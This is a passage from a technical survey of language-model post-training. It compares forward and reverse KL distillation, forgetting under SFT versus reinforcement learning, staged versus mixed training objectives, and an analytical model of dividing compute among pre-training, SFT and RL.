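Across all the long runs, training on the student's own text raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on single attempts and 3.0 on repeated attempts. The reverse KL raised single-attempt accuracy by 1.2 points but lowered repeated-attempt accuracy on average, and it drove the entropy of the next-token distributions close to zero. The student's responses also grew until they hit the length limit. In these experiments, the source of the text affected accuracy more than the direction of the KL did, and the direction mainly determined how varied the student's outputs remained.

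The lost variety hurt later reinforcement learning. The student from the last row began that stage at about 45% and fell to about 36%, while the one from the row above rose from about 40% to 45%. A loss with mostly forward KL and some reverse KL kept most of the accuracy without the growth in length. Another remedy started on-policy training with short responses and lengthened them only while entropy stayed above a threshold. This raised the average single-attempt score over four benchmarks from 36.4% to 40.0% and cut the average length by two thirds.

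Training on student text takes extra compute because the student must keep generating it. When responses were short and compute was equal, reusing stored teacher text was more efficient.

### Does on-policy data reduce forgetting?

Textbooks call the forward KL mode-covering and the reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a cluster of likely responses. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) uses this distinction to explain why reinforcement learning narrows a model's range of responses. In two studies, reinforcement learning preserved a model's earlier abilities better than SFT did, although the distinction seems to predict the opposite.

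In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time: following instructions, answering general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or reaching a target number by arithmetic (Countdown). They then measured the average change on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests. For SFT, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated the training responses. The table gives percentage points gained on the trained task and lost on the others; a negative loss is an improvement.

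| Model and task | SFT: gain, loss | REINFORCE: gain, loss | GRPO: gain, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2, 5.6 | 5.7, 2.9 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4, 14.6 | 6.4, −0.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4, 29.2 | 11.9, −0.1 | 29.2, −0.3 |

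Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a seven-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They used dozens of runs with different settings to compare SFT and GRPO at the same score on the new task. The models kept their earlier abilities nearly intact under GRPO, even without a KL penalty, but lost them under SFT, most steeply on mathematics. In a separate test on the chemistry task, larger Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off under SFT.

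Both teams then asked which ingredient was responsible. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO, and forgetting stayed about the same except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Their REINFORCE runs, which dropped the advantage estimate, learned less but also forgot little in most cases. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives on the chemistry task:

| | Correct responses only | Correct and incorrect responses |
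|---|---|---|
| Current model writes the responses | REINFORCE with weights 1 and 0: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Other models write them in advance | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO, a relative of DPO: more forgetting |

The objective in the top left cell is a forward KL fit at each step, and training with it caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. The source of the samples therefore mattered more than a reverse KL or negative weights, neither of which is needed for low forgetting.

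Limiting forgetting may not require fresh samples at every step. Chen and colleagues had the model generate new responses at the start of each pass and fine-tuned it on the correct ones. This matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task, with mild or no forgetting. Generating all the responses once, from the initial model, was not enough to prevent forgetting. When trained this way on MMLU, a one-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 under GRPO.

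Shenfeld and colleagues offer the more general explanation that forgetting depends on how far the model moves from its starting point. They measure this distance as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ on the new task, where $\pi_0$ is the initial model. The distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for a small image classifier, the figure Lambert quotes in his textbook, and 71% for language models. The classifier forgot even less with SFT than with reinforcement learning when they constructed labels that were fully correct and as close as possible to its initial predictions. Language models fine-tuned on responses from an RL-trained model did as well as that model. On this view, on-policy sampling helps because it leads to a solution near the initial model, and static data from a nearby distribution can do the same.

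Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across their runs. On MMLU, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model moved further when it trained on the 70-billion-parameter model's responses than on its own initial ones (a KL of 48.4 against 39.3), yet it forgot less (28.9 points against 34.6). The poor result with its own initial responses is hard to reconcile with the distance explanation, because their target is the success-conditioned distribution, which is the closest distribution to the initial model that always succeeds. The model may have learned the particular texts it trained on, since it had at most five responses per prompt and saw them repeatedly. It ended up much further from its starting point than under GRPO, where the KL was 4.1.

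*RL's Razor* also proves that policy gradients converge to the successful distribution closest to the initial model, assuming that each update fits the current success-conditioned distribution completely, or with errors that add up to a finite total. Ordinary gradient steps may not satisfy this assumption. On the toy prompt, the closest successful distribution gives B twice the probability of C, but small exact gradient steps move the model towards producing only B.

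On-policy training does not guarantee that a model keeps its existing abilities, and SFT does not always damage them. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports that a mild SFT run improved GSM8K scores with almost no forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning on demonstrations from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model, whose own responses were more similar to the demonstrations. The fine-tuned Qwen model also beat the RL-trained models on a set of hard science questions outside the training tasks.

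Chen and colleagues try to reconcile their results with the textbook account through a simulation in which one bell curve represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, it forgot slightly less when trained with the forward KL, losing 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve compared with 0.70 under the reverse KL. When the model had two curves, it lost 0.12 under the forward KL, while training with the reverse KL moved the second curve to the new task and left the first largely in place. Training with the reverse KL also caused forgetting if the new task was far enough away.

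*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses the two-curve case mathematically. Let $b$ be the probability that the model gives to old behaviour. If the data contain only new behaviour, and old and new behaviour do not overlap, the forward KL is $\log\frac{1}{1-b}$ plus a term that does not depend on $b$. The logarithmic term falls from 1.39 at $b = 0.75$ to zero at $b = 0$, so training removes the old behaviour entirely. Minimising the reverse KL to a target that includes the old behaviour keeps that behaviour. However, the two objectives differ in target as well as direction. If old examples make up 20% of the SFT data, minimising the forward KL also keeps the old behaviour, with an optimum at $b = 0.2$.

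The forward KL covers the modes of its target, but SFT data for a new task usually omit the old modes, so the forgetting experiments neither confirm nor refute the textbook account. The distillation experiments test it more directly because they hold the teacher fixed, and in them the reverse KL did produce the narrower model. The two-curve models are also incomplete, because they put old and new behaviour into one distribution, whereas the benchmarks measure forgetting on prompts that the new task never includes. Training changes the model's behaviour on those prompts only through shared parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain why a larger shift on the new task causes more forgetting.

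## Running stages in sequence: forgetting, order and the division of compute

Each stage of a standard pipeline starts from the previous stage's final parameters and minimises its own loss. Running the stages in sequence does not generally minimise the sum of their losses. Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and two stages with losses $\theta^2$ and $(\theta - 1)^2$. The first stage ends at $\theta = 0$ and the second at $\theta = 1$, where the losses are 1 and 0, for a total of 1. Minimising the sum directly gives $\theta = 0.5$, where each loss is 0.25 and the total is 0.5.

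Stopping the second stage early can close this gap. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step on $(\theta - 1)^2$ covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 1. After three steps, $\theta$ is 0.488 and the total loss is 0.50. In one dimension, every stopping point between 0 and 1 minimizes some weighted sum of the two losses.

With more parameters, stopping early may not be enough, even when one model could bring both losses to zero. Let the losses be $\theta_1^2$ and $(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 1)^2$. Both are zero at $(0, 1)$, and joint training reaches that point. In a sequence that starts at $(0, 0)$, the first stage changes nothing because its loss is already zero. The second stage has the same gradient for both parameters, so it moves them equally and ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$, with a total loss of 0.25. Stopping at the best point along the way still leaves a total loss of 0.20. Repeating the two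 stages helps here, since each further round halves $\theta_1$. When the losses conflict, as in the one-parameter example, repeating full stages only moves the parameter back and forth between 0 and 1.

### A theorem for SFT and preference learning

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, proved a result of this kind for DPO and SFT. They describe the model by

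$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top \phi_{y,x})}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\theta^\top \phi_{y',x})}$$

where $\phi_{y,x}$ is a fixed list of features, of bounded size, for each prompt and response. This is exact for a language model if training changes only the last layer. Both losses are then convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best one.

The theorem concerns the weighted sum $\lambda f_{\mathrm{DPO}} + (1 - \lambda) f_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, where $\lambda$ is the importance of the preference data. It states that, for some datasets, DPO followed by an equal number of SFT steps leaves this sum at least a constant above its minimum, for every $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1 and however long the two stages run.

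The proof uses a single parameter, one preference pair and one demonstration, for which the losses are

$$f_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = \log\left(1 + e^{5 + \theta/2}\right), \qquad f_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = \log\left(1 + e^{-\theta/2}\right)$$

DPO always pushes $\theta$ down and SFT always pushes it up. The average of the two losses is lowest at $\theta = -5$, where it is 2.58. DPO's push fades once $\theta$ falls below about −10, so the first stage does not go much lower. SFT keeps pushing at nearly full strength until $\theta$ is close to zero, and a long enough second stage ends above zero, where the average loss is at least 2.85. The preference pair and the demonstration have different prompts, so their labels don't contradict each other. They conflict only because both depend on the same parameter.

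The theorem shows only that such datasets exist, and real ones may not be like this. It also assumes that the second stage runs as long as the first, so stopping the second stage early could still give a good result.

Fernando and colleagues propose two alternatives. At each step, ALRIGHT takes a DPO step with probability $\lambda$ and an SFT step otherwise. The average step follows the gradient of the weighted sum and, assuming convexity, the distance from the minimum after $T$ steps shrinks at least as fast as $\log T / \sqrt{T}$. MAXRIGHT measures how far each loss is above the best value found by training on it alone, weights the two gaps by $\lambda$ and $1 - \lambda$, and takes a step on the loss with the larger weighted gap. It can save memory by comparing the gaps only every ten steps or so. With 1,000 steps between comparisons, the model swung back and forth between the objectives,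 much as it does when full stages alternate.

They compared both methods with staged training and with a direct mixture, which computes both losses at every step and took over 50% longer to run. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B at $\lambda = 0.25$, 0.5 and 0.75. For these settings, the staged model received three, two and one passes of SFT, followed by one, two and three passes of DPO. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's response to the one in the preference dataset.

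| Method | MMLU accuracy (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Staged | 73.2, 72.8, 72.7 | 57.2, 65.6, 59.4 |
| Direct mixture | 73.5, 73.4, 72.3 | 81.9, 84.2, 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7, 72.7, 75.5 | 88.3, 85.8, 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4, 73.4, 74.2 | 86.6, 86.1, 83.8 |

All three joint methods raised the win rate by at least 18 percentage points. The differences on MMLU were small, and ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT both scored slightly below staged training at one setting.

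The theory does not clearly predict the gain in win rate. DPO came last in the staged runs, so forgetting should have affected the SFT data rather than the preferences. The gain may have arisen because GPT-4 wrote the SFT responses, and a closely related judge may give higher scores to a model whose outputs still resemble them. The joint runs also had a stopping criterion that the staged runs lacked. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for mixing as a practical choice than for forgetting as the reason it helps.

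### Can SFT and reinforcement learning be decoupled?

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, asked the same question about SFT and reinforcement learning and answered that neither order preserves what the earlier stage achieved. For SFT followed by RL, they assume that SFT has matched the data distribution $\mu$ exactly and that RL with a KL penalty then reaches its tilted target. Taking the logarithm of that target and averaging over the demonstrations gives

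$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\text{after RL}) = L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\text{before}) + \log Z_\beta - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[r(y)]$$

for each prompt, where $Z_\beta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[e^{r(y)/\beta}]$. The exponential is a convex function, so the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is at least the exponential of the average of $r/\beta$ (Jensen's inequality). The added terms are therefore never negative.

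On the toy prompt, a perfect SFT model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. RL with $\beta = 1$ changes them to 0.04, 0.75 and 0.21, which raises the SFT loss from 0.802 to 0.837. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss rises by 0.89. All of the increase comes from A, the demonstrators' mistake, since B and C both become more likely. So a higher SFT loss is a problem only if the developer wants to keep everything the demonstrators did. If all the demonstrations had earned the same reward, the RL target would equal the SFT model and the loss would not change.

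The assumption of perfect SFT matters too. If a model already minimises the SFT loss, no later stage can lower it further. If RL with $\beta = 1$ starts from the toy base model instead, it lowers the SFT loss from 1.29 to 0.96, because both the demonstrators and the reward favour B and C.

Niu and colleagues prove that SFT after RL lowers the reward, but their proof assumes that any movement away from the RL model reduces the reward in proportion to the KL divergence. This assumption fails whenever several responses earn the same reward. For example, if responses B and C earn the same reward, a model that always writes B can learn from demonstrations of both without losing any reward. They also prove a weaker bound without this assumption. If SFT moves the model a KL distance of at most $K$, and rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the expected reward can rise by at most $R\sqrt{2K}$, which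 does not rule out SFT improving on the RL model.

In their experiment, Qwen3-0.6B judged whether English sentences were grammatical. When GRPO followed SFT, the SFT loss rose abruptly and eventually exceeded the original model's. In the reverse order, accuracy ended at about 67%, down from 69% before any training. But the SFT data and the reward used the same correct labels, so one model could have satisfied both objectives apart from small differences in answer format. The decline in accuracy therefore looks more like a failure of optimisation than an unavoidable trade-off, and it was observed in one small model on one task.

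In *SRFT* (2025), running SFT after RL also gave worse results on every benchmark tested, while RL after SFT brought substantial gains. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) offers a possible reason. SFT changed the parameters in every layer much more than RL did, so it may overwrite what the model learned during RL. If this is right, the effect of the order depends on the size of the updates, and it could reverse if the RL stage made the larger ones. This explanation also fits the finding that training on a model's own responses tends to cause less forgetting ("What changes when the model produces its own training data").

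### When a later stage preserves or improves an earlier one

In the two-parameter example, the second stage damaged the first because minimizing the second loss changed a parameter that the first stage needed. If both losses had moved that parameter in the same direction, the second stage would have helped. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, found both outcomes when they applied DPO twice in a row. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four datasets, each divided into two objectives, and tried the objectives in both orders. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

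Each score below is the percentage of held-out pairs in which training increased the model's preference for the better response, relative to the original model. A score of 50 means no net change. All scores are for the objective that came first. The "second objective alone" column shows results after the first stage of the run in the opposite order.

| Dataset and order | Second objective alone | After first stage | After both stages |
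|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 41.1 | 67.0 | 61.4 |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 38.1 | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 45.3 | 86.1 | 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 51.2 | 66.0 | 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 73.5 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 51.4 | 67.3 | 57.4 |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 85.8 | 85.1 | 87.8 |
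| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 84.3 | 82.4 | 84.1 |

In five of the eight cases, the second stage lowered the score on the first objective by 6 to 11 points, though never to the original model's level. In the other three, the score rose slightly. The column for the second objective alone shows that these were the cases where training only on the second objective had clearly improved the score on the first, while in the other five it had little effect or a negative one. Eight cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a developer could predict forgetting by first training on each objective separately.

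Order also had a small effect on the final model. On both safety datasets, starting with harmlessness gave final scores that were 0.5 to 2.4 points better on both objectives. Each result comes from a single run, so differences this small may be noise.

Averages hid differences between response pairs. When training on harmlessness followed training on helpfulness in PKU-SafeRLHF, the average preference for the more helpful response roughly doubled even though the share of pairs that had improved fell by ten points, because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others. In HH-RLHF, the same order did the most damage to pairs on which the model had been most confident, but in UltraFeedback the most confident pairs gained the most.

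Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether forgetting occurs because the gradients of the two objectives point in opposite directions, which would put the cosine of the angle between them near −1. The cosine was between −0.007 and 0.028 in all eight runs, so the gradients were nearly at right angles. The researchers conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause, and suggest that forgetting occurs because the model drifts or because one objective has a stronger signal than the other.

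This evidence is weaker than it looks. The adapters have about 84 million parameters, and two random directions in so many dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.0001 in magnitude, so even −0.007 is far larger than chance would typically produce. Many steps with a slightly negative cosine can also add up to real damage. Near the optimum of the earlier loss, its gradient is close to zero, but a sufficiently large move in almost any direction still raises the loss because the loss curves upwards.

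### Accuracy after SFT and results after RL

Developers often start reinforcement learning from the SFT model with the best benchmark scores. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and evaluating them on seven mathematics benchmarks. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after GRPO.

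Repeating data and training on short solutions both raised SFT scores in ways that were particularly misleading about performance after RL. Mistral-NeMo-12B's SFT accuracy kept improving for up to four passes over the data, but its accuracy after RL stopped improving at two. Some repetition was still useful, since in most experiments two passes over half the examples worked better than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. Training on short solutions raised SFT accuracy faster than training on a random selection did, but often led to worse models after RL.

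The effect also depended on the base model. More SFT examples improved Mistral both before and after RL. They improved Qwen3-4B before RL but left its final accuracy unchanged. When Kang and colleagues repeated the SFT data instead, Qwen3's final accuracy fell. In *Jigsaw-R1* (2025), which trained models to solve visual jigsaw puzzles, SFT before RL likewise made RL less effective. But in *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025), more SFT reduced the gain from RL without changing which model did better. The SFT score therefore helps predict performance after RL in some settings but is misleading in others.

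One reason is that accuracy after SFT measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds, while RL learns from groups of attempts. Suppose model A solves one prompt 90% of the time and never solves a second, for an average of 45%, while model B solves each prompt 30% of the time. With 16 attempts per prompt, model B has a 99.7% chance of solving each prompt at least once. Model A's chance averages only 50%, because it almost always solves the first prompt but never the second. RL can therefore learn from both prompts with model B, but only from the first with model A, despite model A's higher accuracy.

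Pass@k with a large $k$ measures this directly. Kang and colleagues found that both pass@k and the loss on held-out solutions predicted results after RL much better than accuracy did. The held-out loss rises when a model overfits, even while its benchmark scores are still improving. These measures raised the explained share of variation in post-RL results by up to 0.5.

*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) changes SFT itself to improve coverage. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as a response becomes more likely, even after the response is common enough for repeated sampling to find. TailSFT records the loss on each demonstration before training, then skips the demonstrations in each batch whose loss has fallen the most, so more of the training goes to responses the model still rarely produces.

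The toy prompt shows why the starting loss is useful. If only the nine correct demonstrations are available, seven of B and two of C, standard SFT ends at 78% B and 22% C. In an idealised version of TailSFT, a demonstration stops counting once the model's probability for it reaches a fixed multiple of its original value. With a multiple of 2.22, B stops at 66.7% and C at 33.3%. This is the base model's success-conditioned distribution, which standard SFT would have replaced with the proportions in the small sample. Malladi and colleagues prove that if this distribution is the target, the right multiple always gives coverage at least as good as standard SFT, but their theorem does not provide a way to find that multiple.

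On OLMo-3 7B, TailSFT raised pass@16 by up to 17 percentage points on programming and 3 on mathematics, although one mathematics benchmark did not improve. Single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) sometimes fell. On the programming benchmark MBPP+, it dropped from 53.0% to 51.4% while pass@16 rose from 74.7% to 78.8%. After GRPO, models that started from TailSFT were up to 3.9 points more accurate on single attempts. An SFT model that scores worse on the usual measures can therefore be a better starting point for RL.

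### A solvable model of three stages

Experiments with language models are too expensive for researchers to vary every stage at once. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a model that is simple enough to analyse with equations but still has counterparts to pre-training, SFT and RL.

The inputs are random vectors with $D$ dimensions. A fraction $\rho$ of these dimensions carries the signal and has variance 1. The rest is noise with a smaller variance $\Delta$. In pre-training, a linear autoencoder learns to compress and then reconstruct $N = \alpha D$ unlabelled vectors. In doing so, it learns the directions in which its data vary most. With unlimited data these are exactly the signal directions, but with a finite sample the learned directions are slightly off. The features stay fixed after pre-training.

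The later stages train a student to make yes-or-no decisions from the features. A teacher that sees the full signal determines the correct answers. Each episode consists of $T$ decisions, like the steps of a mathematical solution.

In SFT, the student receives a label for every decision and adjusts its weights whenever its answer differs from the label. A fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong. In RL, the student makes all $T$ decisions without labels and receives a reward only if every decision is correct. It updates its weights only after a reward, which reinforces all $T$ decisions.

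If the student makes each decision correctly with probability $P$, independently of the others, it earns the reward with probability $P^T$. The table shows this for episodes of 12 decisions.

| Accuracy of one decision | Chance of a reward | Episodes per reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0002 | 4,096 |
| 0.60 | 0.002 | 459 |
| 0.75 | 0.03 | 32 |
| 0.90 | 0.28 | 3.5 |

A student that guesses at random therefore learns almost nothing from RL for a long time. Once its accuracy starts to rise, rewards become more frequent, which speeds up learning further, so the plateau is followed by rapid improvement. SFT has no plateau, because a guessing student gets half the decisions wrong and learns from each mistake. If SFT raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.75, rewards become 130 times as frequent, and RL can start without the plateau.

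Rewarding episodes that are only mostly correct also shortens the plateau. With fixed learning rates and no limit on the size of the weights, requiring eight correct decisions out of ten instead of all ten makes learning 36 times as fast at the start. But it makes the final improvement much slower, because the student is also rewarded for episodes that contain mistakes.

### The inverse-square-root law

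Pre-training limits how accurate the student can become, because it never sees the part of the signal that the autoencoder missed. For large $\alpha$, the lowest achievable error is approximately

$$e(\alpha) \approx \frac{\Delta \sqrt{1 - \rho}}{\pi (1 - \Delta)} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

Errors in the learned directions make a fraction of the teacher's signal variance unrecoverable, and this fraction shrinks in proportion to $1/\alpha$. The square root arises because the chance of a wrong decision depends on the angle between the teacher's signal and its best available estimate, and for small errors this angle is the square root of the unrecoverable fraction. If 1% of the variance is unrecoverable, the angle is about 0.1 radians and the chance of a wrong decision is $0.1/\pi$, or about 3%.

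With the paper's usual values of $\rho = 0.2$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the limit is 1.6% at $\alpha = 4$ and 0.8% at $\alpha = 16$, so four times as much pre-training data halves the error. Patel and colleagues found that the final errors of SFT and RL follow the same law, though both remain above the limit.

Better pre-training also makes SFT less sensitive to wrong labels, but it does not always remove their effect. In a version of the model that lets the weights grow freely, the SFT error approaches $\arccos(1 - 2\epsilon)/\pi$ no matter how much pre-training data there is, where $\epsilon$ is the fraction of wrong labels. With 5% of the labels wrong, this floor is about 14%.

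A longer SFT stage also lowered the error that RL eventually reached, with diminishing returns. This holds when the size of the weights is fixed and the learning rate is set at each moment to improve accuracy as fast as possible. So even in such a simple system, the final result of RL can depend on its starting point as well as its objective.

### How to divide the compute

The last step is to choose how much compute each stage should receive. In the paper's units, the budget $B$ must satisfy

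$$5M\alpha + T(\xi_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \xi_{\mathrm{RL}}) \leq B$$

where $M$ is the number of pre-training updates and each $\xi$ is the number of episodes in a stage divided by $D$. Patel and colleagues searched numerically for the split that gives the highest final accuracy, with SFT always before RL.

Pre-training receives the largest share at every budget shown. This depends partly on the assumed compute requirements. With 1,000 pre-training updates, raising $\alpha$ by 1 takes 5,000 units, so even a budget of 50,000 used entirely for pre-training would reach only $\alpha = 10$.

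With 20% of the labels wrong, the best share for RL first rises with the total budget and then falls. Two other results may explain this. Better pre-training shifts the best split towards RL when the fine-tuning budget is fixed. A larger fine-tuning budget shifts it towards SFT when pre-training is fixed, because a longer SFT stage improves the accuracy that RL eventually reaches. A larger total budget allows more pre-training and more fine-tuning, so the two effects oppose each other, and the second may outweigh the first at larger budgets.

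At a fixed total budget of 50,000, the best share for RL also grows as labels get noisier, since RL's rewards are always correct in this model. With perfect labels, SFT uses the fine-tuning compute most efficiently.

Patel and colleagues also compared the full pipeline with versions that skip a stage, in a setting where 30% of the labels were wrong. SFT alone did better than RL alone at small compute budgets because RL used most of its compute on the plateau. At larger budgets, RL alone did better because it avoided the noisy labels. Using both stages was best whenever compute was the limiting factor.

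One experiment tested whether SFT shortens the plateau in a real language model by training OLMo-2 1B on GSM8K with RL, starting either from the base model or from checkpoints with different amounts of SFT. Across three random seeds, the base model's reward initially stayed near zero, while the models with prior SFT improved faster. This confirms that SFT can shorten the plateau, but the experiment did not test the inverse-square-root law or the recommended division of compute.

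The recommended shares should not guide a real training budget, because the model leaves out too much. Its networks have a single layer, and its features stay frozen during fine-tuning, so neither SFT nor RL can improve or damage what pre-training learned. The decisions in an episode are independent, whereas an early mistake in a real solution usually spoils the later steps. The model assumes that SFT and RL use the same compute per episode, although a language model in RL has to generate its responses one token at a time. It also ignores the cost of collecting demonstrations. The equations are approximate, though they closely match simulations of the same system.

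In an extension of the model with eight separate skills, only some of which the task uses, RL strengthened the useful skills and weakened the unused ones only slightly. This agrees with the mild forgetting that experiments have found under RL, but each skill in the extension has its own weights. In a language model the skills would share parameters, and this sharing causes the conflict in Fernando and colleagues' proof.

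### Why one theory favours mixing and the other favours stages

Fernando and colleagues assume that the losses conflict and that the developer wants a compromise between them, so a stage that erases part of an earlier one is a serious problem. Patel and colleagues instead assume that SFT and RL teach the same task from the same teacher, apart from label noise, and they measure only accuracy on that task. Erasing part of an earlier stage then does little harm, because RL moves the student towards the answers that SFT was already teaching.

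They also differ in when each loss is useful. SFT and DPO both compute a gradient from fixed data, so a step on either loss can make progress from the start of training. In Patel and colleagues' model, nearly all RL updates are zero while the student is guessing. With 12 decisions per episode, an equal mixture of SFT and RL would waste almost half its compute at first. Running SFT first avoids this waste. The convex analysis lets both stages run for as long as necessary, so this waste does not affect its conclusion.

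However, Patel and colleagues compared their pipeline only with SFT alone and RL alone, not with a mixture of the two. Their results therefore show that combining SFT and RL helps, but not that separate stages are the best way to combine them. SFT updates within a mixture would also raise the student's accuracy and end the plateau, though later than a separate SFT stage would. After that, a mixture could keep some SFT in every batch and so avoid the forgetting that the convex analysis predicts.

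A developer can have both advantages by changing the mixture during training, starting with mostly SFT and adding RL as rewards become more frequent. Staged training is the special case in which the share of RL jumps from zero to one. Hybrid Post-Training, which chooses between a demonstration and the model's own attempts, makes a similar change separately for each question. Whether such schedules save compute in practice has to be measured (see "Experiments that remove the boundaries between stages"). Any savings should depend on how often the starting model already succeeds, since a model that earns rewards from the first batch has no plateau for SFT to shorten.

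## Experiments that remove the boundaries between stages

Developers have mixed data from different stages since the first RLHF pipelines, initially to repair the damage that one stage did to the results of another. Later experiments replaced the sequence of stages with a mixture whose proportions change during training.

### Early mixtures

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage made the model worse on some public benchmarks, so Ouyang and colleagues added the pre-training loss to the objective:

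$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\mathrm{pre}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the pre-training text and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The extra term reduced the losses on all the affected benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short passages, the model even passed GPT-3, though it remained behind on translation and two reading tests. Ouyang and colleagues also tried strengthening the KL penalty instead. That cost much more reward and never fully restored the reading scores. The penalty compares the two models only on responses to the RL prompts, while the pre-training term trains directly on other text.

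Wang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *UFT*, merged SFT with preference learning. They score every response between 0 and 1, treat $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the model's implicit reward, and fit this reward to the score $s$. With a squared error, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{UFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) - s\right)^2\right]$$

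A score of 0.5 trains the model to keep the response's probability unchanged. Demonstrations get a score of 1, so the loss always pushes their probability up, as in SFT, but unlike in SFT the push weakens as the probability rises. At $\beta = 0.01$, it falls to 42% of its initial strength once the response's log-probability has risen by 100 nats.

The loss leaves out the normalising constant $Z(x)$, which DPO cancels by comparing two responses. As a result, the scores can be impossible to match. If every response to a prompt scored above 0.5, all of them would have to become more likely at once, which is impossible because their probabilities must sum to 1.

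For Mistral 7B, the mixture contained 20,000 demonstrations and 20,000 examples with feedback. The model scored 46.0% on a test of following instructions, compared with at most 26.8% for SFT followed by any of three preference methods. However, the staged models probably had a problem other than staging, because their answers were at least five times as long as the SFT model's and their conversation scores were lower.

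The comparison for Qwen 32B is more informative because its staged baseline worked. Compared with running SFT first and then the same preference method, training on both kinds of data together raised the instruction-following score from 57.3% to 64.1% and a truthfulness score from 62.7% to 66.7%. The average over twelve benchmarks rose by about one point. The ratio of demonstrations to feedback data also mattered in the Mistral experiments. As Wang and colleagues increased the demonstrations from 16,000 to 260,000 and kept the feedback data fixed, the truthfulness score fell from 56.7% to 50.2%.

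### A mixture with weights that change over time

Song and colleagues extended the mixture to the whole pipeline. At update $t$, each source $s$ has a prompt distribution $\rho_{s,t}$, a target distribution $\mu_{s,t}$ and a weight $\lambda_{s,t}$, and the weights add up to 1. The model minimises a single cross-entropy loss on the combined distribution:

$$q_t(x,y) = \sum_s \lambda_{s,t}\; \rho_{s,t}(x)\, \mu_{s,t}(y \mid x), \qquad L(\theta; q_t) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim q_t}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

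The sources are pre-training text, midtraining text, demonstrations and the model's own successful responses. Staged training is the special case in which each source in turn has weight 1 while the others have weight 0. In what the paper calls unified training, the sources can overlap.

As in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (MaxRL), the target for the model's own responses moves, but with constant weights and fresh samples the updates follow the gradient of one fixed function, in which $p_\theta$ is again the success probability:

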